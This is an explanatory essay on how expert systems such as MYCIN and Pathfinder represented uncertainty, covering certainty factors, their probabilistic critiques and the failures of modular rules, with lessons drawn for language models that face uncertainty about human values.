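# Uncertainty in expert systems and its lessons for AI uncertainty about values

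## Expert systems, degrees of belief and uncertainty about values

An expert system is a computer program that draws conclusions from knowledge its builders obtained from human specialists, often in the form of if-then rules. Much of the pioneering work was in medicine, where a finding rarely proves a diagnosis, so the programs needed to record how strongly one thing supported another. From the mid-1970s to the early 1990s, designers argued over how to do this. Some attached certainty factors, numbers they had devised themselves, to each rule. Others used Dempster-Shafer theory, which allows evidence to partly support a conclusion without treating the remainder as support for its opposite. Others still held that ordinary probability would be enough if it could be written compactly, which Bayesian networks made possible. Designers now face the same problem of how a program should represent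 its uncertainty in AI systems that have to judge what people want or what is right.

### What a rule looked like

The dispute centred on MYCIN, a program that a Stanford group began in the early 1970s to advise physicians on choosing antibiotics for serious infections. The team's own history, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, lists three goals for an expert system: expert-level answers to complex problems, reasoning that people could understand, and room to add new knowledge easily. MYCIN's two main parts were a knowledge base, which held the rules, and a separate inference engine, which applied them to each patient.

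One of MYCIN's best-known rules concerns the bacterium streptococcus. If an organism is gram-positive (it keeps a violet dye that laboratories use to sort bacteria), is round, and grows in chains, the rule concludes that there is "suggestive evidence (.7)" that it is streptococcus. The engine mostly ran such rules backwards. To identify an organism, it looked for rules with conclusions about its identity, then for other rules that could establish their premises, and asked the physician when it needed data.

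The rules came mainly from two Stanford physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, it was useless to ask them to "tell us all that you know". Instead, the programmers discussed difficult patients with them, asked them to justify each question or decision, and wrote down the small pieces of knowledge that came out. The physicians could read a rule, criticise it and see its effect without worrying about the order of the rules. This method depended on modularity, the property that one can apply a rule without regard to what else one knows or how one established its premise, and a good part of the later trouble comes from relying on that property.

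MYCIN's builders had borrowed the rule format from DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that worked out the structure of unknown organic compounds. DENDRAL's main data came from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that bombards a sample with high-energy electrons and records the fragments. Its rules had no numbers for uncertainty. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the MYCIN team's history, explains that the chemists' rules nested inside one another in a way that kept contradictory evidence from arising. The program could therefore work without representing uncertainty, even though the chemistry involved chance. According to a footnote in the chapter, DENDRAL's model largely ignored the statistical side of fragmentation and treated each event as either happening or not.

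Cohen and Axline, MYCIN's medical experts, kept using phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to", and no overall scheme for nesting their rules emerged. The team therefore let a rule reach its conclusion with a stated degree of belief. They also stored a weight with every value in MYCIN's records, so that the program could keep several rival identities for one organism. DENDRAL's engine could rely on a fixed hierarchy, but MYCIN's had to try every rule that bore on a hypothesis, because further rules might strengthen or weaken the case for it.

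The team at first intended the .7 to be a probability, and only gradually moved away from that interpretation.

### Prior, posterior and stakes

In this literature a probability is usually a degree of belief, or credence, and not a frequency. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991), in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, put the difference this way: someone who treats probability as belief will assign one to an event that belongs to no repeatable series, such as the discovery of a room-temperature superconductor before the year 2000, and someone who treats it as frequency will not. The prior is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before seeing some piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects the two, and its simplest form uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

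posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises belief, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence is irrelevant.

Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani built Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (1992) describes a pathologist who puts the probability of mononucleosis, a benign infection, at 0.9 and that of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, at 0.1, so the odds of Hodgkin's are 1 to 9. Suppose the pathologist then notices a feature that appears in 60 percent of Hodgkin's cases and 10 percent of mononucleosis cases (these figures and those that follow are invented). The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 9 and the probability of Hodgkin's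 rises to 0.4. A second feature with a likelihood ratio of 3 would bring the odds to 18 to 9, or a probability of about 0.67.

Multiplying by 3 in the last step is valid only if the two features are conditionally independent given the disease, meaning that once we know which disease the patient has, seeing one feature doesn't change the probability of the other. If the second "feature" is really the first one seen again under a different stain, it adds no evidence, and the right answer is still 0.4.

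Probability alone does not settle what to do. Decision theory also gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad it is regardless of how likely it is, and recommends the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. If a missed cancer is a loss of 100 units and a correct decision is a loss of 0, the best choice for the earlier patient with a 0.1 chance of Hodgkin's depends on how bad that patient considers needless cancer treatment. A patient who rates it as a loss of 5 should start treatment, because treating now has an expected loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and waiting has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10. A patient who dreads treatment more and rates it as a loss of 20 should wait, because the expected loss is 18 from treating and still 10 from waiting, even though the two patients agree about the medical facts. After the first extra feature raises the probability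 of Hodgkin's to 0.4, both should be treated, since even the second patient faces an expected loss of 12 from treating and 40 from waiting.

### The early Bayesian programs

Bayesian methods for diagnosis were not new when MYCIN's builders considered them. Henrion and colleagues trace explicitly Bayesian work on diagnosis back to Ledley and Lusted in 1959 and Gorry and Barnett in 1968. The obstacle was the number of probabilities required. With ten diseases and twenty findings, each either present or absent, there are 1,024 possible combinations of diseases and 1,048,576 possible patterns of findings. A complete table would need a probability for each pattern under each combination of diseases, more than a billion in all.

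The early programs got round this by assuming that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that the findings are conditionally independent given each disease. In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, a reposted article from the early 1990s, Heckerman (2016) describes this approach under its name at the time, "idiot-Bayes". The two assumptions reduce the billion numbers to ten priors and two hundred conditional probabilities. Séroussi (1986), in *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain when Taking into Account Interactions*, notes that the independence assumption also let researchers estimate probabilities from small samples and kept the procedures easy to program. Heckerman says the assumptions made such systems practical to build but were often inaccurate.

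The record is mixed on how much the inaccuracy hurt. In 1971 a surgical unit in Leeds tried a program of this family on 304 patients with acute abdominal pain. The program's favoured diagnosis was right in 91.8 percent of cases, and the most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 79.6 percent. The setting suited the program because fewer than 3 percent of the patients had anything outside a list of seven categories, which made the assumption of one disease from a fixed list nearly true. Later results were much worse. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a program for the same complaint on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals and found it right 48 to 59 percent of the time. An amended version was right 56 to 62 percent of the time, and the clinicians were right 65 percent of the time. Sutton concluded that programs built on Bayes' formula had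 no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

There is evidence against blaming the independence assumption for the Scottish figures. *The Relative Accuracy of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs*, an older study that its journal put online in 2018, compared several designs on 1,270 cases of abdominal pain of suspected gynaecological origin, and taking interactions between findings into account brought no significant gain in accuracy. Accuracy here means ranking the correct disease first. A program that counts connected findings twice pushes its probabilities too close to 0 or 1, but it may still rank the same disease first. This error matters little to a physician who only wants the most likely diagnosis, but a physician who has to weigh a 10 percent risk of cancer against months of harsh treatment needs the probability itself to be right, which tests of accuracy do not measure.

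By the early 1970s many AI researchers had given up on probabilistic methods. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, recall that Gorry, who had helped build one of the first Bayesian programs, came to reject these methods along with flowcharts. Henrion and colleagues write that researchers perceived decision theory as "hopelessly intractable" and too poor a language for the structure of human knowledge. Barclay Adams, who published a formal analysis of MYCIN's method in 1976, holds in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that the use of Bayes' theorem was limited chiefly by the lack of figures for the prior and conditional probabilities.

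Two complaints are combined here, and they have different answers. The first is that nobody has the data. Henrion and colleagues reply that a credence does not need a large sample, because an expert can state one from experience and revise it with Bayes' theorem if data arrive later. Pathfinder shows that this can work on a large scale. Its later version contained more than 14,000 probabilities, some of them around one in a million, and Heckerman and colleagues took most of them from expert judgment because the experiments would have required far too much time and money. The second complaint is that a full table can have a billion entries, too many for any expert to fill in, even by guessing. Solving this problem requires a way to specify which facts bear directly on which, so that most of the table follows from a small part of it. AI had no such method in general use in the mid-1970s, when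 MYCIN's builders were choosing their numbers.

### Being unsure about values

Most of the uncertainties in a diagnostic program can be checked. A culture will usually identify the organism within days, and a biopsy or the later course of the illness shows whether the patient had Hodgkin's disease. No such test can settle which utilities the program should use. Heckerman and colleagues argue that they should be the patient's, since the pathologist only provides information and patients may differ dramatically in how they feel about the same outcomes. But they admit that assessing every patient's utilities would be extremely slow and expensive. They instead used the utilities of their own pathology expert, Bharat Nathwani, and had Pathfinder recommend only which features to examine next, because those recommendations, unlike a final diagnosis, were not sensitive to a patient's preferences.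 This was a sensible workaround for pathology, but a program that has to recommend treatment cannot use it.

Pathfinder's difficulty was uncertainty about *what a person wants*. There is at least often a fact of the matter, and the patient's words and past choices are evidence about it. This evidence can mislead, because people say what they think the doctor hopes to hear and choose badly when frightened. Still, a credence of 0.7 that this patient would rather wait seems to be the same sort of thing as a credence of 0.7 that the patient has streptococcus.

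Uncertainty about what is right can remain even when we know what everyone wants. Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed and two patients who want it. One is younger, and the other will die sooner without it. Doctors may know both prognoses exactly and still not know who should get the bed. Philosophers use the term "moral uncertainty" for uncertainty about what is right or good that would remain if all other facts were known. It is not obvious what would count as evidence on such questions.

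On some questions, *values may be unsettled*. A patient who has never thought about trading fertility against a better chance of survival may have no preference until somebody asks, and the preference she then forms may depend on how they ask. A society facing a new technology can be in a similar position, and some philosophers think that certain moral questions have no determinate answer. In such cases there may be no fact to assign a probability to. Saying that there is a 0.6 chance that the patient prefers the treatment presupposes that she either does or does not. From here on, the term value uncertainty covers both wants and moral questions. It is often hard to tell from outside whether the answer is unknown or does not exist.

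All of this applies to language models in everyday use. Their developers commonly show people pairs of answers from a model, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The people who compare the answers may be reporting what they want, what they think is right, or an opinion they formed on the spot, and a single score does not record which. The designers of MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, also used a single number for a judgment that combined several things, and they and their critics spent some fifteen years working out which parts of the approach were flawed and which were sound. Some of what they learned is arithmetic and applies to any subject, such as the fact that counting the same evidence twice misleads a program. Other lessons depended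 on someone eventually being able to check the diagnosis against a laboratory culture. The question for what follows is which lessons still hold when no laboratory test can settle the answer.

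## How MYCIN's certainty factors worked

Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan published MYCIN's alternative to probability in the 1975 paper *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine*. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984), the team's history of the project, reprinted it. The model's central quantity is the certainty factor (CF), a number from -1 to 1 that measures how far evidence raises or lowers belief in a conclusion. The .7 in the streptococcus rule is a CF.

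### Why the team gave up probability

Bayesian programs were usually criticized for needing data that were scarce, and MYCIN's physicians could not supply the missing numbers. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, reports that the team never got as many separate numbers from its experts as a full Bayesian calculation would have required. Shortliffe and Buchanan also wanted the rules to stay modular, so that they could correct one without reworking a table of probabilities for everything else.

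Their other reason came from an expert's reaction to the streptococcus rule. The expert accepted its strength of 0.7, but would not accept that the organism had a 0.3 probability of being something else, which must follow if 0.7 is a probability. The rule's three findings were evidence for streptococcus, so it made no sense to count them as evidence of strength 0.3 against it. Shortliffe and Buchanan concluded that the expert's number was not a probability, and that a program should keep support for a conclusion separate from support for its negation.

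The expert was right about the evidence, but this is not really an objection to probability. Suppose the findings raise the probability that the organism is streptococcus from 0.1 to 0.7. The probability that it is something else then falls from 0.9 to 0.3. That 0.3 is what remains of the earlier doubt, and it need not be treated as evidence against streptococcus. The findings have a likelihood ratio of 21, which is strong support. The expert had noticed the difference between how strongly evidence supports a claim and how probable the claim is given that evidence. People can confuse the two on any subject, including what a patient wants.

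### What a certainty factor measures

Patrick Suppes, a professor on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed the team to say whether they were modelling how physicians do think or how they ought to think. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, they answered that they were doing neither, and mainly wanted a program that performed well. But Suppes also urged Shortliffe to relate the numbers to ordinary probability, and the 1975 paper does so through two quantities, a measure of belief (MB) and a measure of disbelief (MD). Write P(h) for the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence and P(h|e) for its probability afterwards:

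MB = (P(h|e) - P(h)) / (1 - P(h)) if the evidence raises the probability, and 0 otherwise

MD = (P(h) - P(h|e)) / P(h) if the evidence lowers the probability, and 0 otherwise

CF = MB - MD

MB is the share of the existing doubt that the evidence removes. In the example above, the findings reduced the doubt from 0.9 to 0.3, so MB is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. MD is the share of the existing belief that the evidence removes, so a finding that cut the probability from 0.1 to 0.05 would have an MD of 0.5 and a CF of -0.5. For the hypothesis "not streptococcus", the three findings have a CF of -0.67, the negative of their CF for streptococcus. The two CFs add up to 0 instead of 1, as the expert had asked.

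The programmers rarely calculated CFs from these formulas. A few CFs came from published statistics, such as those linking the cause of meningitis to the patient's age. For most rules, the programmers asked the expert how much learning the premises strengthened their belief in the conclusion.

MYCIN's experts were not asked for priors. If a hypothesis has a very low prior, its certainty factor (CF) is close to its posterior probability. MYCIN chose among about 120 organisms, so it was reasonable to treat each one as improbable at first. However, MYCIN used the same scheme for yes-no questions, such as whether an organism is significant or a contaminant, where one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 0.5. A finding that raises a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.7 has a CF of only 0.4. An expert's answer of "0.7" therefore means different things in the two settings.

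A CF could also combine different kinds of judgment in one number. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* concedes that a CF of 0.2 could mean a fairly exact 20 percent increase, or a hunch, held with only 20 percent confidence, that some link existed. A rule's author had no way to record which was meant. Many CFs also reflected the danger of leaving an organism untreated.

### Combining the numbers

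Heckerman illustrates the arithmetic with a burglar alarm. Dr. Watson, a neighbour who likes practical jokes, calls Mr. Holmes to say that Holmes's alarm is ringing. Suppose another neighbour, Mrs. Gibbons, also reports the alarm. She has an occasional drinking problem but is far more reliable than Watson. Holmes has three rules. Watson's call supports "the alarm is ringing" with a CF of 0.5, Gibbons's call supports it with a CF of 0.9, and a ringing alarm supports "there is a burglary" with a CF of 0.99.

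When two rules favour the same conclusion, with CFs X and Y, MYCIN uses *parallel combination*:

combined CF = X + Y × (1 - X)

Watson's call leaves half the doubt, and Gibbons's call removes nine-tenths of that half, so the combined certainty factor is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The order of the calls doesn't change the result.

When the conclusion of one rule is the premise of the next, MYCIN multiplies the premise's CF by the next rule's CF. This is called *serial combination*. The alarm has a CF of 0.95 and the burglary rule has a CF of 0.99, so "burglary" has a CF of 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94.

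Under parallel combination, the CF rises quickly as more rules support the same conclusion. Three rules with a CF of 0.3 each produce 0.66, and ten produce 0.97. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that if many small pieces of evidence applied, every hypothesis would end up around 0.99, and strong support would be indistinguishable from weak. The team thought of ways to damp the effect but built none of them, because only a few rules in MYCIN usually bore on any one conclusion.

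When a rule has several premises joined by "and", their combined CF is the lowest among them. Shortliffe (1976) works through an example in *Details of the Consultation System*, using a rule for the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. The rule has a CF of 0.8 and requires the organism to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic (able to grow in air). If these three facts have CFs of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the combined premise has a CF of 0.6, and the conclusion has a CF of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

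For premises joined by "or", MYCIN took the highest CF, so the wording of a rule affected the result more than it should have. A physician who thinks that any of three findings supports a disease to degree 0.4 can write either one rule that joins them with "or" or three separate rules. If all three findings are present, the single rule yields 0.4 and the separate rules together yield 0.78. The team knew of the problem by the mid-1970s. MYCIN's format encouraged rule authors to write separate rules, and the fix would have been easy, but nobody made it because "a clear need never arose".

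### The 0.2 cutoff

MYCIN treated a premise as unknown unless its CF was above 0.2. Raising a premise's CF from 0.20 to 0.21 therefore raised the support that a fully certain rule gave its conclusion from 0 to 0.21. The cutoff wasn't part of the theory, but it served a practical purpose. A sick patient shows a little evidence for almost every disease, and without some threshold the program would have asked the physician about remote possibilities and recommended drugs against nearly all of them. Shortliffe says the team chose the value empirically, and *Major Lessons from This Work* calls it arbitrary.

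The 0.2 cutoff affected how people wrote rules. Two rules that each support streptococcus at 0.1 combine to 0.19, which is too low for MYCIN to keep considering the organism, so an author who wanted two weak signs to count had to choose the rules' CFs with the cutoff in mind. Victor Yu, who was developing the meningitis rules, used a scale with steps of 0.05 that started well below 0.2, and this started an argument by email in February 1976.

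William Clancey, then a student on the project, objected that nobody had a reliable sense of the difference between 0.05 and 0.1, and that small changes in this range decided whether later rules would run. He had found that above 0.2, changing a CF by as much as 0.2 did not affect which rules succeeded. Yu replied that this was certainly not true of the meningitis rules.

Jan Aikins, another member of the group, worried that if the team gave each number a strict meaning, specialists elsewhere would disagree with the numbers and might refuse to use the program. Yu thought this was an argument *for* strict meanings. If a physician on the East Coast had data against one of their CFs, "then we had better know about it". Yu's argument was stronger, because experts with quite different opinions can agree on a number if its meaning is vague. The same is true when people put numbers on how acceptable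 something is.

### One contrary finding

MYCIN originally handled mixed evidence by pooling all the supporting rules into one MB and all the opposing rules into one MD, then subtracting MD from MB. This worked badly when a hypothesis had a lot of support. Eight or nine favourable rules with CFs between 0.4 and 0.8 bring MB to about 0.999. If a single contrary rule with a strength of 0.8 then succeeds, the result is 0.999 - 0.8 = 0.199, which is just under the cutoff, so MYCIN would drop a hypothesis that nearly all the evidence favoured. Because MB can never exceed 1, one strong contrary rule could cancel most of the support from any number of favourable rules.

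William van Melle, another member of the team, replaced the subtraction, and from about 1977 the new version ran in all the systems built with EMYCIN, the general tool that the group had made from MYCIN's engine. Parallel combination stayed as it was for two CFs with the same sign. For CFs with opposite signs the new formula was:

combined CF = (X + Y) / (1 - the smaller of X and Y, ignoring signs)

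In the same case this gives 0.199 / 0.2, leaving support of about 0.99. When the evidence is nearly balanced, the result is small, so 0.55 and -0.5 combine to 0.1. The program could also update a single CF for each hypothesis instead of storing MB and MD separately. This works because, as University of Texas at Austin's *Certainty Factor Combination* points out, the order of the rules does not affect the result. A finding that rules out a hypothesis has a CF of -1 and still overrides any support short of proof. If one rule proves a hypothesis and another disproves it, the formula gives 0 / 0, which is undefined.

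Heckerman later showed that the revised function follows exactly from Bayes' theorem if one reads a CF as a rescaled likelihood ratio. However, *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986) shows that the 1975 definition of a CF is inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used.

### MYCIN against the specialists

An earlier trial of MYCIN on blood infections had gone well but was hard to interpret, because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) designed a stricter test, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and two bacterial cases. The task was to choose drugs before anyone had identified the organism.

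Each case had ten prescriptions. One was the treatment the patient had received, one came from MYCIN, and the rest came from five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student, who all worked from the same written summary. Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, then wrote their own recommendation for each case and rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They did not know who had written which prescription, or that one prescriber was a computer program.

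| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or equivalent (of 80) | Cases in which most judges accepted the therapy (of 10) | Cases in which the therapy missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
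| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty members averaged 55.5 percent. MYCIN beat the best of them by two ratings out of eighty, on ten cases, which is too small a margin to show that the program was better than a specialist. The differences across all ten prescribers were statistically significant, but this could be due as much to the student's low score as to MYCIN's high one. The study does show that outside experts found MYCIN's advice about as acceptable as that of good specialists, and clearly more acceptable than a student's.

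In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority of the judges, it had prescribed penicillin alone, while many or most of them preferred other drugs, usually two together. The penicillin covered the organism that was eventually identified in all three cases, so a score of 65 percent also does not mean that MYCIN was wrong a third of the time. The physicians who had treated the patients never missed a treatable organism either, but often because they gave several broad drugs at once. In six cases they gave two or three drugs where one or none was needed.

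Yu and colleagues judged treatments by whether the drugs covered the organism and by whether experts approved of the choice, and these two standards could give different results. They included expert approval because medicine often has no single right treatment, and they suggested that evaluators could use the same blinded ratings in other fields that often have no single right answer. On a moral question, expert approval would be the only standard available.

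### Rounding the numbers

The team had long wondered how much the CFs contributed to results like these. In 1979 Clancey and Gregory Cooper reran the same ten meningitis cases after rounding every CF in the rules to a coarser scale. With ten intervals the permitted values were 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and with two they were 0, 0.5 and 1. They rounded negative CFs the same way and kept van Melle's combining function throughout.

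| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases with the same organisms (of 10) | Cases with the same therapy (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 |

Even with three intervals, half the cases came out exactly as before. With two, only one case kept its list of organisms, but the recommended therapy was the same in seven. Yu's belief that the meningitis rules depended on finer distinctions did not hold up, at least for treatment.

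The collapse in performance at two intervals may be due to the CFs that experts chose for MYCIN's rules, which bunched around 0.8 and 0.2. With three intervals, these values round to 0.67 and 0.33. With two, they round to 1 and 0, so the program discards its weak evidence and treats much of its strong evidence as proof.

The program tolerated the milder rounding partly because its chains of rules were short. Premises often held with a CF of 1.0, so few multiplications could compound an error. Most conclusions rested on a single rule, and MYCIN used parallel combination for only a few key questions. At the end, MYCIN sorted the candidate organisms by CF and cut the list at the largest gap, which small changes in the numbers seldom moved. Even a different list could lead to the same prescription, because a single drug often works against many organisms.

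These findings limit what the meningitis evaluation can show about certainty factors. The evaluation tested the rules, the numbers, the combining functions and the method of choosing drugs together. Its good result showed that the combination was sufficient for the job, which *Major Lessons from This Work* itself calls "a weak claim". If coarse rounding barely changes the treatment, many other sets of numbers would have passed the same evaluation. A different calculus might have passed too, though Clancey and Cooper did not try one. Yu and colleagues did not mention the formulas when explaining the program's performance, which they credited to detailed and current medical knowledge, a systematic approach that never left out a rare disease, and the clinical judgment behind the rules.

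Good performance also took away the incentive to repair the model. In January 1976 Shortliffe wrote an internal memo that set out five alternatives to it and favoured one that used prior probabilities. The team never built it, partly for lack of time but mostly because MYCIN was already doing so well. Some members also preferred to ask experts for only one number per rule, even if that made the model less theoretically sound.

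That was defensible for MYCIN, because it only had to sort hypotheses into rough groups and then choose drugs that covered the leading ones. *Major Lessons from This Work* says that four or five grades of strength were enough, and that the ranking within a group was not to be trusted. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* also says it is doubtful that the model could have identified the single best diagnosis. Much of the tolerance for imprecision came from the drugs, since one drug could cover several hypotheses. A program that is unsure what someone wants has a similar margin for error when one option would suit all the likely preferences. When the preferences conflict, it has to choose between them, and the quality of its numbers matters much more.

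## Why certainty factors failed on connected evidence

Shortliffe and Buchanan proposed certainty factors as an alternative to probability. In 1976 Barclay Adams showed that much of their model was equivalent to probability theory with the assumption that pieces of evidence are independent of one another. The assumption makes no difference when only one rule bears on a conclusion, but it can be badly wrong when several do. In the 1980s David Heckerman and others worked out the conditions under which it is wrong.

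### Probability under another name

Adams's paper, *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, starts from MYCIN's measure of belief (MB), the share of the existing doubt about a hypothesis that a finding removes. The remaining share, 1 - MB, equals the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is false, divided by the finding's overall probability. For independent findings, these remaining shares multiply, as they do in MYCIN's parallel combination formula. Shortliffe and Buchanan had chosen the formula on intuitive grounds, and Adams derived it from Bayes' theorem.

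The derivation requires findings to be independent among all patients, as well as among those with the disease and those without it. This unusually strong assumption limits which CFs can occur together. Suppose a disease has a prior of 1/11 and a finding has an MB of 0.7 for it. The finding multiplies the probability of the disease by 8, to 8/11. A second independent finding of the same strength would multiply it by 8 again, to 64/11, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. The second finding's MB can therefore be at most about 0.04. But MYCIN's physicians set the number for each rule separately, so nothing stopped them from writing two rules at 0.7.

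Adams also showed that CFs can rank hypotheses in the wrong order. Suppose a patient may have either or both of two conditions, and the evidence raises the probability of the first from 0.8 to 0.9 and of the second from 0.2 to 0.8. The first is still more probable, but its CF is only 0.5 because the evidence removed half of the remaining doubt about it. The second has a CF of 0.75, so it ranks higher. A CF measures how much belief has changed, so ranking by CF is only safe if all the hypotheses started out equally probable.

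Heckerman found another fault in the 1975 definition. The final probability can depend on the order in which a physician enters two test results, which should not matter. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* gives the example of a hypothesis with a prior of 0.4, one finding that supports it with a CF of 0.7, and another that counts against it with a CF of -0.5. If the program takes the favourable finding first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If it takes the unfavourable one first, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

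Heckerman therefore dropped the definition and kept the requirements that MYCIN's combining function was meant to satisfy. For example, order should not matter, a CF of 0 should change nothing, and equal and opposite CFs should cancel. He proved that any measure of changing belief that meets these requirements must be a rescaled likelihood ratio. For the function that MYCIN used after van Melle's revision, with L as the likelihood ratio, the scale is:

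CF = (L - 1) / L if L is at least 1

CF = L - 1 if L is below 1

In the burglar-alarm example, Watson's CF of 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 2, meaning that he is twice as likely to call if the alarm is ringing as if it is not. Mrs. Gibbons's CF of 0.9 corresponds to a ratio of 10. The product is 20, which converts back to a CF of 19/20, or 0.95. Multiplying ratios also works for mixed evidence. A CF of 0.999 is a ratio of 1,000 and a CF of -0.8 is a ratio of 0.2, so their product is 200, or a CF of 0.995, which is the same result van Melle's formula gives.

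Heckerman's definition gave CFs a clear meaning, but it differed from the 1975 definition. The streptococcus findings discussed earlier, with a likelihood ratio of 21, have a CF of 0.67 under the 1975 definition and 0.95 under Heckerman's. An expert asked only how strongly the findings supported streptococcus could have answered in either sense.

### Three jars of jelly beans

We can multiply likelihood ratios only if the findings are conditionally independent given the hypothesis, and also given its negation. The second condition is harder to meet. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, explain why with three opaque jars. One holds a black and a white jelly bean, one holds two white, and one holds two black. Someone hands you a jar at random, and you draw one bean at a time from it, putting each back before drawing the next.

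The rule "if the bean is black, then this is the mixed jar" should have a CF of 0 on the first draw. The mixed jar gives a black bean half the time, and so do the other two jars taken together, so the likelihood ratio is 1. But if you have already drawn a white bean, you can't have the all-black jar. Drawing a black bean then excludes the all-white jar too, which proves that you have the mixed jar, so the same rule now needs a CF of 1.

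Draws from any one jar are independent, so the "idiot-Bayes" assumption behind the early Bayesian programs holds exactly. But the draws are not independent given "not the mixed jar", because that covers two very different jars and each draw changes which of them is more likely. Heckerman concludes that with more than two rival hypotheses, CFs require an independence that is "essentially impossible" to achieve, even where the idiot-Bayes assumption is true. MYCIN had far more than two, since it chose among about 120 organisms. Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of the Bayesian programs, but they made a stronger one.

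### Three failures of modularity

Logical rules are modular, meaning that they hold whatever else we learn. If two lines are parallel, for example, they do not intersect. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a reposted paper from the 1980s, Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) argue that the builders of expert systems wrongly expected uncertain rules to be modular too. A programmer can add or delete an uncertain rule and the program will still run, but the numbers on the other rules may no longer be right.

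Holmes's burglar alarm, which an earthquake can also set off, shows one way this happens. Heckerman adds two rules to Holmes's original three. A radio report supports "there has been an earthquake" with a CF of 0.9998, and an earthquake supports "the alarm is ringing" with a CF of 0.95. Suppose both neighbours have called, which puts "burglary" at 0.94, and Holmes then hears the radio report. He should worry less about burglars, since the earthquake accounts for the noise. But under MYCIN's functions the report raises "the alarm is ringing" from 0.95 to nearly 1, which raises "burglary" to 0.99. Even if neither neighbour had called, the report alone would have put "burglary" at 0.94.

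The burglary rule uses only how strongly we believe the alarm is ringing, but the reason for that belief also matters. A neighbour's call is an effect of the alarm, so it should raise our belief in the alarm's possible causes. An earthquake is itself a cause, and the more strongly we believe one happened, the less we need another cause to explain the alarm.

Holmes could add a rule by which an earthquake counts against a burglary, with a CF of -0.7. But then, on a day when nobody had reported an alarm, news of an earthquake would make him more confident, without justification, that his house was safe. His only other option within the CF model is to write a separate rule for each combination of observations. In Heckerman and Horvitz's version, a phone call with an earthquake report supports burglary with a CF of 0.1, and a call without one supports it with a CF of 0.8. This works, but if Holmes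 has to infer the earthquake from many small clues, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of clues. A Bayesian network avoids this by recording how likely the alarm is under each combination of its causes.

A second failure involves evidence with a common source. Henrion (1986), in *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems*, imagines someone following the news of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. A radio bulletin reports that several thousand people may have died. The listener doubts it at first, but believes it more as other stations and the newspapers report the same. A few days later the listener learns that every report came from one wire-service story, based on a single unconfirmed telephone interview from Moscow. The listener's belief should drop again, and most people would manage this without training in statistics. Henrion points out that none of the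 better-known schemes for uncertainty in expert systems could do it, because each made a fixed assumption about how sources were related.

D'Ambrosio works through the example with numbers in *Process, Structure, and Modularity in Reasoning with Uncertainty* (2013), a reposted paper from the late 1980s. One report gives "thousands dead" a probability of 0.7. A second report, which the program assumes is independent, raises it to 0.91. When the user enters that both reports have the same source, the probability returns to 0.7. The program can reverse the increase because it recorded the reports' independence as an assumption, which it can withdraw. Two MYCIN rules with CFs of 0.7 would also combine to 0.91, but the result would stay at that value.

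Some proponents of non-probabilistic methods saw it as an advantage that these methods required no assumptions about dependence. Henrion compares them to a settler in Alaska who hopes to deal with the winter by adopting the language of a tropical people with no word for snow.

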